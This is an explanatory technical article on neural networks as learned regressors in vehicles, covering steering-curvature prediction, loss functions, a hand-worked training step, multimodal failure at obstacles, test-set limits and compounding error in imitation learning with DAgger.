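# Neural networks as learned regressors in vehicles, and how they are verified

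## What a learned regressor is and where vehicles use one

A learned regressor is a function that computes a continuous quantity, such as a distance or an angle, from measurements, and that is learned from recorded examples rather than built from rules written by an engineer. Vehicles use learned regressors to estimate how far away things are, to predict where a car should go next and, in some designs, to steer it.

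Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a simple learned regressor they built at the chip maker NVIDIA. A single camera films the road ahead, and a neural network turns each image, thirty a second, into one number that sets the steering. The number is a curvature, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The group used 1/r rather than r because a car driving straight has an infinite turning radius but zero curvature. Negative values mean left and positive values mean right, so 0.01 is a right-hand bend with a radius of 100 m. The software has no component for detecting lane markings, guard rails or other cars, and no "if, then, else" rules for steering in response to them, because the project's main motive was to avoid needing either.

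### A function with adjustable numbers

In symbols, a regressor is y = f(x; w), where x is the input (for a camera, the brightness values of all the pixels), y is the output, and w is the set of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The form of f stays fixed, but with different weights the same image gives a different curvature.

A classifier picks a category from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", while a regressor returns a number on a scale. Many object detectors do both at once, classifying the object and estimating where the edges of the box around it lie. The two tasks need different measures of error in training. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) describes the squared difference between the output and the desired number as a simple choice for regression. For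 classification, developers usually use cross-entropy instead, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the right category.

The difference also matters for checking the result. A label is right or wrong, but a curvature of 0.011 where a human driver chose 0.010 can be judged only once somebody states how much error is tolerable, and that amount differs between an empty motorway and a road shared with a cyclist.

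A neural network builds f out of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum z through a simple non-linear function. According to Grigorescu and colleagues, the most common one in computer vision is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Without a non-linear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

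A network with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Let x be the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, in metres, and let y be the curvature to steer:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, −x − 0.2)

y = −0.01 h₁ + 0.01 h₂

If the car is half a metre too far right, then x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.3, and h₂ = 0 because −0.7 is negative. The output is −0.003, a gentle left turn with a radius of about 333 m. At x = −0.7 the second unit is active instead, and the output is 0.005, a right turn. At x = 0.1 both units return zero and the car goes straight.

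Anyone can see from these formulas that the car does not steer within 20 cm of the centre, and that beyond this it steers back, more sharply the further out it is. Six numbers define the whole rule, and changing just one can break it. If the first −0.2 became +0.2, a car exactly on the centre line would get an output of −0.002 and drift left.

NVIDIA's 2016 network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. Five of the layers are convolutional, meaning they slide the same small grids of weights across the whole image, so the network can have about 27 million connections with only 250,000 parameters. Current models are far larger. NVIDIA's Matt Cragun presented a driving model with 34 billion parameters at an industry summit in Japan in September 2026, and the company shrinks it to roughly 2 billion for use in a car, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), an account of the event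 in the Japanese business magazine 日経ビジネス電子版 Special.

### What "black box" means

An engineer who has the file for such a network can read every weight and repeat the arithmetic for any image, so the common term "black box" is slightly misleading. But unlike with the two-unit network above, the engineer cannot tell from the weights why a particular image led to a particular curvature.

Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, describe a large network as an extremely complex system of rules that come from training and are too numerous for a person to comprehend. They attribute this complexity to driving itself, and judge from experience that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". The group's 2016 paper reports a more practical difficulty. Because training adjusts all the layers together, Bojarski and colleagues could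 not say where in their network the detection of road features stops and the control of steering begins, so a tester has no separate lane finder to take out and examine.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

How much this matters depends on where the vehicle uses the regressor. In a modular design, each component passes its results to the next. Grigorescu and colleagues divide the work into perception and localisation, route planning, a lower-level planner that chooses the car's behaviour, and motion control. Regressors can appear at most of these stages. One may estimate the distance to the car in front or the vehicle's position in its lane, and another may predict a cyclist's path as a series of future positions. Not every component has to be learned. For example, a neural object detector can pass its results to A*, a classical path-search algorithm that an engineer can follow step by step.

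An end-to-end network is trained as one piece to turn sensor data into a driving command or path, and it replaces most of the modular pipeline. In its safety report on autonomous vehicles, NVIDIA calls the modular approach "AV 1.0" and the unified one "AV 2.0".

End-to-end networks differ in what they output. By 2020 the NVIDIA group's network, by then called PilotNet, produced lane boundaries and a desired trajectory, and a separate control system turned the trajectory into steering. The network in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, changed in the opposite direction. It used to predict the path a human would take, and an optimiser then worked out a feasible motion to get there, which took careful tuning. From version 0.9.6, according to the project's *Releases* page, the model "directly outputs curvature". comma.ai's release post *openpilot 0.10* explains that the developers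 had at first only moved the optimiser into training, where it supplied the actions that the network had to reproduce. So an end-to-end network can still carry hand-made engineering in its training targets, which inspecting the car's software will not reveal.

One argument for end-to-end design is that interfaces lose information. A planner that receives a list of objects and lane lines can't use anything the list leaves out. Bojarski and colleagues say they saw hand-engineered interfaces fail to capture or pass on what later stages needed. Another argument is that engineers choose intermediate training goals such as lane detection partly because people can interpret them, and the best lane detector won't necessarily produce the best driving. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, quotes a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, saying that human values are very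 hard to write as code and easier to learn from data.

The main argument for modular design is that it makes faults easier to find. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check the object list. The fault is in perception if the pedestrian is missing from the list, and in the planner otherwise. Each interface is also a natural place to state a requirement, for example that distance estimates stay within five per cent. Elluswamy himself grants that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning.

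Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, objects to both extremes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It says that a large collection of small specialised modules is unmaintainable at scale, and that nobody can easily tell how a pure network from pixels to steering reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

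Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that tries to keep explicit interfaces without passing everything through them. Its parts exchange learned internal signals, so training can adjust the whole model together, but it also produces explicit objects, attributes and road layouts. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. This seems the most sensible of the positions, but the part of the model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so the check may not rest on wholly separate evidence even though it is separate software. NVIDIA's design, as Cragun presented it in September 2026, goes further in separating the two, because a classical software stack and a learned one each propose a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks between them.

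All of these companies sell, or hope to sell, the design they recommend. But even Waymo, the sharpest critic of pure end-to-end driving among them, now trains its own model end to end.

### From ALVINN to the present fleet

Researchers built networks that could steer vehicles before the hardware made them practical. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a network with 30 hidden units that steered a vehicle on public roads using coarse camera and range-finder input. DAVE followed in 2004, from a six-month project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It was a model car 50 cm long with two cameras, and its network learned from a human driving it by remote control. DAVE could drive through a littered construction site for tens of metres, but in complex surroundings it averaged only about 20 m between crashes. It also tended to drive towards the sun when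 the sun was low in the picture, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

According to their developers, learned networks now do most of the driving in several systems on public roads. The clearest case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Article 39*, an undated Tesla filing that seeks exemptions from European rules, describes the core of the system as a neural network that imitates good human driving. The input comes mainly from eight cameras. Tesla says owners have driven over 10.5 billion km with the feature active. The filing gives the learned trajectory as one reason the system does not fit regulations that assume fixed rules. The system is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE, so a human driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible.

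Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, which it launched in Austin in June 2025. In an investor update, Tesla (2025) described the service's approach as "a camera-only architecture with neural networks". The company had registered 476 robotaxis in Texas by 22 September 2026, according to *让人类交出方向盘* in the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. That count does not measure how many of them were carrying passengers.

Waymo's fleet belongs on the list too, although the company is known for its laser scanners and detailed maps. In its 2025 post, Waymo says that a generative machine-learning model produces the trajectories, and that the software in the car mirrors the structure of the large model from which it is derived. This supports the conclusion in the title of Understanding AI's article, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Going by the companies' own descriptions, the systems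 differ mainly outside the network, in the sensors, the maps and the checks on the network's output. Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, with no human driver, and had covered more than 200 million miles that way by August 2026.

openpilot is the smallest of these systems and the most open about its methods. The paper *Learning to Drive from a World Model* trains a driving network without any hand-coded driving rules, and comma.ai's post of the same title states that openpilot now uses such networks. Others have signed contracts but have yet to deliver. Mercedes-Benz agreed in September 2026 to put the AI Driver of Wayve, a British developer, into its cars within two years, as reported by Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*.

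### Terms for checking such a system

A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and verification checks that a component meets its specification. For example, a specification for the two-unit network might require the curvature to stay between −0.01 and 0.01 for every x between −1 and 1. The curvature is largest in magnitude at the two ends of that range, where it reaches 0.008, so the network meets the specification. This shows that the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range without sampling them. Verifying a camera network is much harder, partly because no one knows how to write "every image of a wet road at dusk" as a condition on pixels.

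Validation means checking that the system does what is needed in real use, including whether the specification was right. A network that steers for the lane centre exactly as required would pass verification, but it should fail validation if it would hit a van parked there. In machine learning, a "validation set" is a set of recorded examples held back from training. Good results on such a set are only one small part of validation in the engineer's sense.

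The operational design domain defines the limits of both activities. It is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. For example, a result from dry motorways supports claims only about dry motorways.

Open-loop testing evaluates a network's outputs on recorded inputs, which those outputs cannot affect. *Curvature-Based End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning at Intersections* (Hajnorouzali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average open-loop error of 0.028 in predicted curvature on its validation set. If the unit is the inverse metre, as is usual for curvature, that error equals the curvature of a circle with a radius of about 36 m. An error of that size would be alarming on a motorway but perhaps tolerable in the middle of a turn. The average alone is not enough to determine whether a car steered by this network would stay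 in its lane.

Closed-loop testing runs the network so that its outputs move a real or simulated vehicle and thereby change its next inputs. (Waymo uses the terms slightly differently, calling a simulation open-loop when the surrounding traffic replays a recording and ignores what the car does.) Closed-loop testing can expose faults that are not visible in individual outputs, as the two-unit network shows. It passed verification, and each of its outputs looks reasonable on its own, but it receives the car's offset and not its heading. When the car starts half a metre to the right of the centre and parallel to the lane, on a straight road at constant speed, the network keeps steering left until the car is within 20 cm of the centre. By then the car is pointing left, so it carries on across to half a metre on the left, then swings back again, and never settles.

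## How training turns examples into a mapping

A person who already knew how the car should steer chose the weights of the two-unit network above. Training gets the weights from examples instead. A developer collects inputs and pairs each one with a target, the output that the network should produce. A program then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

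### Examples and loss

Each training example for NVIDIA's 2016 network paired one camera frame with the curvature the human driver was steering at that moment. By late March 2016, Bojarski and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, rain, fog and snow. They asked drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as usual. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane and sampled ten frames a second, because frames closer together are nearly identical. At that rate, even the full 72 hours would have yielded only about 2.6 million frames per camera.

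The loss is the number that training minimises. The group used the mean squared error, which for N examples with inputs xᵢ and targets tᵢ is

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − tᵢ)²

Errors to the left and right count equally, and an error twice as large counts four times as much. This is another reason to use 1/r as the target rather than r. On a nearly straight road, the turning radius might be 10,000 m in one frame and 20,000 m in the next, a difference no passenger would feel. The squared difference in r is 100 million, which would outweigh every real bend in the data, while the difference in curvature is 0.00005 even before squaring.

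### One training step by hand

Take a network with a single hidden unit, y = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + b₂, starting from w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and both biases at zero. The only example has x = 2 and a target of 0.6.

In the forward pass, the sum inside the unit is z = 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1, the ReLU leaves it at h = 1, and the output is y = 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

The next task is to find how the loss would change if each of the four adjustable numbers rose slightly. These rates of change are derivatives, and together they form the gradient. Backpropagation computes them from the output backwards, using the chain rule:

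- At the output, the derivative of the loss with respect to y is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.
- Since y = w₂h + b₂, the derivative for w₂ is 0.8 × h = 0.8, and for b₂ it is 0.8.
- The derivative with respect to h is 0.8 × w₂ = 0.8. It passes through the ReLU unchanged, because the slope of the ReLU is 1 when z is positive.
- Since z = w₁x + b₁, the derivative for w₁ is 0.8 × x = 1.6, and for b₁ it is 0.8.

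The gradient step subtracts the step size, here 0.1, times each derivative:

| Number | Before | Derivative | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| b₁ | 0 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0.8 | −0.08 |

With the new numbers, z = 0.34 × 2 − 0.08 = 0.6 and y = 0.92 × 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.472. The squared error has dropped from 0.16 to about 0.016.

The output has gone past the target because derivatives describe the loss only very close to the current weights. A second step of the same size brings the output to about 0.617. But a step size of 0.2 in the first step would have moved the output to 0.008 and raised the squared error to 0.35, so developers have to choose the step size carefully.

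If z had been negative, the slope of the ReLU and the derivatives for w₁, b₁ and w₂ would all have been zero. An example that leaves a unit inactive therefore does not contribute to the updates of that unit's weights and bias.

The procedure is the same for 250,000 weights. One backward pass gives all the derivatives and takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, whereas nudging each weight separately would take 250,000 forward passes. In the 2016 network, backpropagation adjusts the five convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers after them, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. The first of the nine layers only rescales the image and stays fixed. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), for instance, describes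 a driving model trained in batches of 12 for 14 epochs.

### Training, validation and test data

A large enough network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the examples, so developers hold some data back. They use one part, the validation set, to choose between versions of the network and between settings such as the step size. They use another, the test set, to measure the performance of the final choice, ideally only once. Each time someone picks a version because it did well on a set, results on that set become a more optimistic estimate of future performance.

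In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA compared ways of cropping the camera image using 20 hours of training data and 14 hours of test data. They picked the best settings on those 14 hours, so the test data was, strictly speaking, a validation set. They sensibly checked the winning settings on a larger collection, with 260 hours of training data and 80 hours of test data.

Consecutive frames of driving video look similar, because a car travelling at 30 m/s moves only 3 m between frames taken ten times a second. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the frames for testing, nearly every test frame will closely resemble one in the training set, so a network that has only memorised the training frames will still score well. Keeping each drive entirely in one set avoids this, and splitting by road and by day is stricter still.

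### Why squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

Two drivers in front of the same view may steer differently, so one input can have many correct targets. Fix an input x, let T be the target that a randomly chosen driver would supply, and let m be the mean of T for that x. If the network outputs a, its expected squared error is

E[(T − a)²] = E[(T − m)²] + (m − a)²

The error T − a equals (T − m) + (m − a). When this is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because T − m averages to zero, leaving the variance of the targets plus (m − a)². The network can affect only the second term, which is smallest when a = m. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data therefore approaches the conditional mean, the average target for each input. The remaining loss is the disagreement among the drivers, which training cannot reduce.

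Raising a by a tiny amount increases the absolute error |T − a| by that amount for every target below a and reduces it by the same amount for every target above. The loss therefore stops falling when half the targets lie on each side, which makes a the median. If three drivers choose curvatures of 0, 0 and 0.03, minimizing squared error gives 0.01 and minimizing absolute error gives 0.

Forecasting theory calls squared error "consistent" for the mean and absolute error "consistent" for the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recommends naming either the score or the desired quantity before anyone submits a forecast. Otherwise, a forecaster may score worse because it submitted a different quantity. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), one of five synthetic forecasters had an average absolute error of 2.106 when it submitted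 the mean of its forecast distribution and 1.330 when it submitted the median of the same distribution. A ranking of driving networks by their average distance from a recorded path may likewise partly reflect which loss each developer chose.

### When the mean steers into the obstacle

Suppose an object blocks the middle of the road, and half the drivers pass it on the left with a curvature of −0.02 and half on the right with a curvature of 0.02. The mean is zero, so a network that has learned the conditional mean perfectly drives straight into the object.

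Mean squared error, the measure used in both training and testing, is even lower for the network that crashes than for one that passes safely. An output of zero is off by 0.02 every time, which gives an error of 0.0004. A network that always passes safely on the right is exactly correct half the time and off by 0.04 the other half, which gives an error of 0.0008, twice as high.

*Mixture Density Networks*, a 1994 technical report, notes that the average of several correct targets is not necessarily correct. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, describe the obstacle case as a problem for their own work at General Motors. *ABC* (2022) reports a measured example from a simple navigation task in which the demonstrations clustered around −1 and 1. The agent trained by ordinary imitation learned to output −0.07 and failed to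 achieve the best reward.

*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the remaining variance into variance within each group of demonstrations and variance between the groups. If drivers who pass the object on the same side differ by a standard deviation of 0.002, the variance within groups is 0.000004, compared with 0.0004 between them. About 99 per cent of the remaining loss then comes from the choice of side, for which the network's output is the worst available.

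Switching to absolute error helps only sometimes. If drivers split evenly, every output from −0.02 to 0.02, including zero, has the same expected absolute error. If 60 per cent of drivers go right, the median is 0.02 and the car gets past, whereas the mean is 0.004.

### Predicting more than one number

One remedy is to have the network output a variance as well as a mean. Training then minimises the Gaussian loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a bell curve with the predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ gives to the target t:

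L = ln σ + (t − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

A larger σ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the ln σ term. For a given input, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns to estimate how widely the targets scatter. *CARIL* (2025) describes regression, usually with mean squared error, as still the dominant choice in end-to-end imitation, and lists its lack of a confidence estimate as a weakness.

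In the obstacle case, though, the Gaussian loss leads to μ = 0 and σ = 0.02. The network still steers at the object, but σ indicates that the prediction is uncertain. A later stage could slow the vehicle when σ is large, but σ is itself a learned output and is not guaranteed to be right for an unfamiliar scene. Prediction intervals with stated coverage need a further step after training. The loss also divides each error by σ², so scenes with a larger predicted σ influence the weights less.

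A mixture output deals with the two sides directly. The network predicts several bell curves, each with a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, and the loss for one example is

L = −ln Σₖ πₖ N(t; μₖ, σₖ²)

where N is the height of the bell curve at t. With one curve this reduces to the Gaussian loss. With two, one can sit at −0.02 and the other at 0.02, and a driver who went left no longer pulls the right-hand answer towards the middle. Glassner and colleagues applied this to whole trajectories, and the car follows the mean of the curve with the largest weight. They warn that the loss can produce very large gradients, so they limited the size of the gradients and held the standard deviations fixed for the first few epochs. When two weights are nearly equal, a small change in the image can also switch the choice from one side to the other.

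A network can instead output several candidate paths with a confidence for each. *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) selects one candidate per example for correction. One of its two selection rules picks the candidate that ends nearest to the human driver's endpoint, so candidates that went the other way are not corrected. A separate cross-entropy loss trains the confidences, and another term penalises closeness to obstacles.

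A developer can also divide the range of curvatures into bins and train a classifier, which can give high probability to "left" and "right" and little to the middle. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that binning introduces rounding error and can separate quantities that should stay coordinated. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) replaces the usual measure of distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's with one that favours choosing a single side. In its small experiments, the learner chose one side, whereas with the usual measures it interpolated unsafely between them.

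Adding information to the input can also remove the ambiguity. By 2020 PilotNet could produce seven paths, including staying in the lane, each half of a lane change in either direction, and taking a fork. During training an extra input identified the manoeuvre in each example, and in the car a navigation system picks among the paths. This works only for manoeuvres that the engineers listed in advance.

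The image may also lack the necessary detail. In PilotNet's early 209 × 65 pixel images, exit ramps were barely visible, and the predicted path swerved just before them. After Bojarski and colleagues gave distant parts of the scene more pixels, the swerving stopped in road tests and the distance between failures in simulation rose by half.

### From a steering command to a path

The 2016 network output a single steering command, which had limits that a better loss could not fix. The path a car follows at a given steering angle depends on the car, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. A single command also does not show where the car will go next, and it is hard to combine with an obstacle detector. The later PilotNet therefore outputs a path of 100 points in three dimensions, spaced one metre apart and measured relative to the car. The regression is the same in principle, but it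 predicts 300 numbers instead of one.

PilotNet's training targets also changed. At first the group used the path the human had driven, reconstructed from speed, motion and satellite-positioning data. After finding that these paths had helped networks exploit flaws in its simulator, the group switched to the centre line between lane edges that human labellers had marked.

Labellers make mistakes, and squared error is sensitive to them. If 99 of 100 nearly identical frames of a straight road have the correct curvature label of 0 and one is wrongly labelled 0.05, the median label is 0, but the mean, which minimises squared error, is 0.0005. A car that holds this curvature for two seconds at 30 m/s ends up 0.9 m to the side.

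PilotNet's predicted path sometimes jittered from one frame to the next. The test car still drove reasonably well because it smoothed out the motion, but overall performance suffered. Bojarski and colleagues traced the jitter to mislabelled training data, and when they removed the bad labels, the path steadied and the driving scores improved. They now run a trained network over newly labelled data and send any large disagreement between the network and the labels to their most experienced labellers. This check is useful, but it will miss the kinds of mistakes that the network has learned to reproduce.

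Bad labels may go unnoticed for a long time because a network trained on them still works, only less well. The group plotted performance against the amount of training data and often saw it level off. Often the cause was corrupt data, though the plateau could easily have been mistaken for a sign that the network was too small. Performance rose again after the group cleaned the data.

Correct but rare examples cause the opposite problem, because they affect an average too little. If 95 per cent of frames show a straight road and 5 per cent a bend with a curvature of 0.01, a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only 0.000005, but it leaves the road at every bend. The 2016 training set therefore contained a higher proportion of curves than the recordings did. Glassner and colleagues instead changed the loss to average over only the few per cent of examples with the highest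 losses, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. They report better results on rare events but somewhat worse results in ordinary driving. Mislabelled frames also tend to have high losses, so clean data matters even more with this method than with an ordinary average.

### A current training objective

NVIDIA's current driving models, the Alpamayo series, still predict curvature. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and then produces an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 0.1-second steps. The developers first tried training on positions, but noise in the recordings often made training worse.

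The training uses two losses. For the first, the developers round the 128 numbers of each path into bins and train the model to predict the bins one after another, with cross-entropy, exactly as it predicts the words of its explanation. For the second, they train a smaller network to generate the continuous path by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an output in small steps. Let a be the path the human drove, ε a set of random numbers from a bell curve, and s a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend aₛ = s·a + (1 − s)·ε together with the scene, and has to output the direction from the noise to the path, a − ε. *nuReasoning* (2026), which uses the same method for a different driving model, writes the loss as

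L = ‖v(aₛ, s, scene) − (a − ε)‖²

In the car, Alpamayo-R1 starts from fresh noise and adds a tenth of the predicted direction ten times.

The loss is again squared error, so the network still learns a conditional mean, but one that now depends on the blend as well as the scene. As s increases, the blend becomes a better indicator of which side the driver took. Suppose passing the obstacle on the left is −1 and passing it on the right is 1. At s = 0 the blend is pure noise, and the predicted direction points to the useless average, 0. At s = 0.5, a blend of 0.5 is about seven times as likely to have come from a driver who went right as from one who went left. By s = 0.8 the same value almost certainly came from a driver who went right, and the remaining steps lead to 1 rather than 0. The side depends on the starting noise, so the same scene can produce different paths on different runs.

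Reinforcement learning then adjusts Alpamayo-R1 using scores for its outputs instead of recorded targets. The scores measure the quality of the explanation, how well it matches the path, and the path itself. The developers regard imitation as only a proxy for what the human driver was trying to achieve.

The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, including 2 billion in the path generator. NVIDIA released the weights on 4 August 2026, according to its *LLM Info* page. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, NVIDIA reports an average position error of 0.911 m over 6.4 seconds, only 5 mm less than the 0.916 m it reports for a predecessor with 10 billion parameters. The metric counts only the best of six generated paths, although a car can follow only one.

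Plain squared error is still used. The model in *SafeDriveVLA* learns its actions and driving modes with cross-entropy, and 20 points of its path with mean squared error.

### What a low test error leaves open

If the test data come from the same population of situations as the training examples, called the training distribution, the test set estimates the average loss over that population. This average only loosely limits the loss in any rare situation. For example, a mean squared error of 0.000001 means a typical curvature error of only 0.001. But in a kind of scene that makes up one frame in a thousand, the mean squared error could be as high as 0.001, and the typical error about 0.03. On a straight road, an error of that size would put the car into a turn with a radius of roughly 30 m.

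A network's test error sets no limit on its error outside the training distribution. For example, we can add a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x − 0.5), to the two-unit network that steers by the car's distance x from the lane centre, and add 0.05·h₃ to its output. As long as the car is no more than half a metre to the right of the centre, h₃ is zero and the two networks give the same output. At x = 0.8 the original outputs −0.006 and steers back to the left, while the new one outputs 0.009 and steers off the road. If every recorded driver stayed within half a metre of the centre, both networks would have the same training, validation and test errors.

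Training would not fix the new network either, because its third unit is inactive on every example. The derivatives for that unit's weights are therefore all zero, and the weights keep their random starting values. Real networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning explains how two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can be equally accurate on the test data and behave differently elsewhere. The NVIDIA group trained PilotNet from three different random starts and measured both the loss and simulated driving performance after every epoch.

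A network may also do well on the test data by relying on a shortcut feature, which is something in the input that predicts the target in the recordings but isn't what a driver should steer by. The loss cannot distinguish the shortcut from the feature a driver should use as long as they occur together, and they also occur together in a test set taken from the same recordings. PilotNet's training set contained images that were artificially shifted and rotated to show how to return to the lane centre. The shifting bent lamp posts and trees in a way that indicated the correct output. To weaken this shortcut, the developers drew each example at random from one of several cameras, so that the same shift produced different distortions.

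Sometimes engineers discover a shortcut only when the surroundings change. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the group trained PilotNet on recordings from the demonstration course during an unusual spell of rain. Performance declined when the sun came out. Shortly before the show opened, the fencing and banners around the track also changed, and the car no longer stayed in its lane, which suggests that the network had been steering partly by them. The group retrained it on the spot with recordings that included different lighting and different objects around the track, and the car drove well throughout the show.

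## What changes when the network steers

Once the network steers, its errors affect the images it receives next. On a straight road at 30 m/s, a constant curvature error of 0.0002 per metre takes the car 81 cm off course in three seconds. The camera then films the road from a position that careful drivers rarely occupy, so the next image may lie outside the training distribution, where a low test error does not guarantee accurate predictions.

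Most theory about learning from examples assumes that every input is drawn independently from one fixed population. Imitating a driver breaks this assumption because the learner's outputs influence its later inputs, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

A one-line model is enough to show what is at stake. Let eₜ be the car's distance from the lane centre at step t, and let

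eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + d

where d is the error that the network adds at each step and a describes how it responds to being off centre. Take ten steps a second and d = 1 cm. If the network removes a tenth of any offset at each step, then a = 0.9 and the offset levels off at 10 cm. If it ignores offsets, a = 1 and the car is 50 cm out after five seconds. If it steers further away from the centre, with a = 1.1, the car is 11.6 m out after the same five seconds. On recordings of good human driving, e stays close to zero, so the test error depends on d and hardly at all on a.

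### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage this feedback can do. In a drive of T steps, each step gets a penalty from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (as bad as possible). If the learner differs from the expert on a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations the expert encounters, its total penalty is at most the expert's plus εT².

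The argument is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations the expert would be in, so the chance of a mistake during the drive is at most εT. After the mistake, the situations may be new and the measured error rate no longer applies, so the argument assumes a cost of 1 for every remaining step. There are at most T of these steps, and multiplying εT by T gives the bound.

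With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 33 seconds at the 30 images a second of NVIDIA's network, a learner whose mistakes did not affect its later inputs would make one mistake on average. When mistakes do affect later inputs, the bound is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, which allows every step to go wrong. A network that disagrees with the expert only on the first step has an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, but if that mistake puts the car in a ditch, all 1,000 steps are bad. If mistakes instead come at random and none is recoverable, about 368 of the 1,000 steps are bad on average. Reducing the bound to one bad step would require an error rate of one in a million.

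Most steering mistakes are much easier to recover from than that, so the bound is a worst case. It also suits regressors poorly, because it counts any difference from the expert as a mistake. A predicted curvature almost never matches the driver's exactly, so ε is close to 1 even for an excellent network. Ignoring differences below some tolerance breaks the argument, because a learner that is slightly off from the start is no longer in exactly the expert's situations.

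*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the cost need not grow quadratically with T when a network learns from recordings. It grows only linearly if the same network acts at every step, the expert is deterministic, the family of possible networks contains the expert, and training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's action. In the paper's experiment with a simulated walking robot, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

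Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reply in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such results require matching the expert more exactly than is possible when actions are continuous. They construct systems in which disturbances die away both with and without the expert's control, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses two candidate systems, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which pair it is imitating. Each expert's behaviour would destabilise the other system, so any behaviour the learner settles on destabilises at least one of them. In the one-line model, this corresponds to a value of a above 1 that the recordings did not reveal.

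In a simulation of one such system, a network trained with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion model, which like flow matching generates its output from noise, did better. Action chunking, which means committing to four or eight actions at a time, helped further. Even so, doing nothing eventually beat every learned controller. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with deliberately more varied demonstrations. In a car, chunking delays reactions, since eight steps at ten a second is 0.8 seconds without a response to new images.

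The exponential result matters for driving because a steering network is usually smooth and deterministic. But the result concerns specially built systems and a learner that has no information about how its actions change the state. Engineers know quite well how a car responds to steering, and Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can in principle avoid the problem.

### DAgger

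Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect examples in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first network on the recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
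4. Add the new examples to all the old ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep whichever network does best on validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, because a poor network mostly reaches situations that a better one would never get into.

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger's added cost is at most u·T·ε_N plus a constant. ε_N is the error of the best single network on the situations from all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 1,000, ε_N = 0.001 and u = 5, the main term is 5, compared with 1,000 under the earlier bound.

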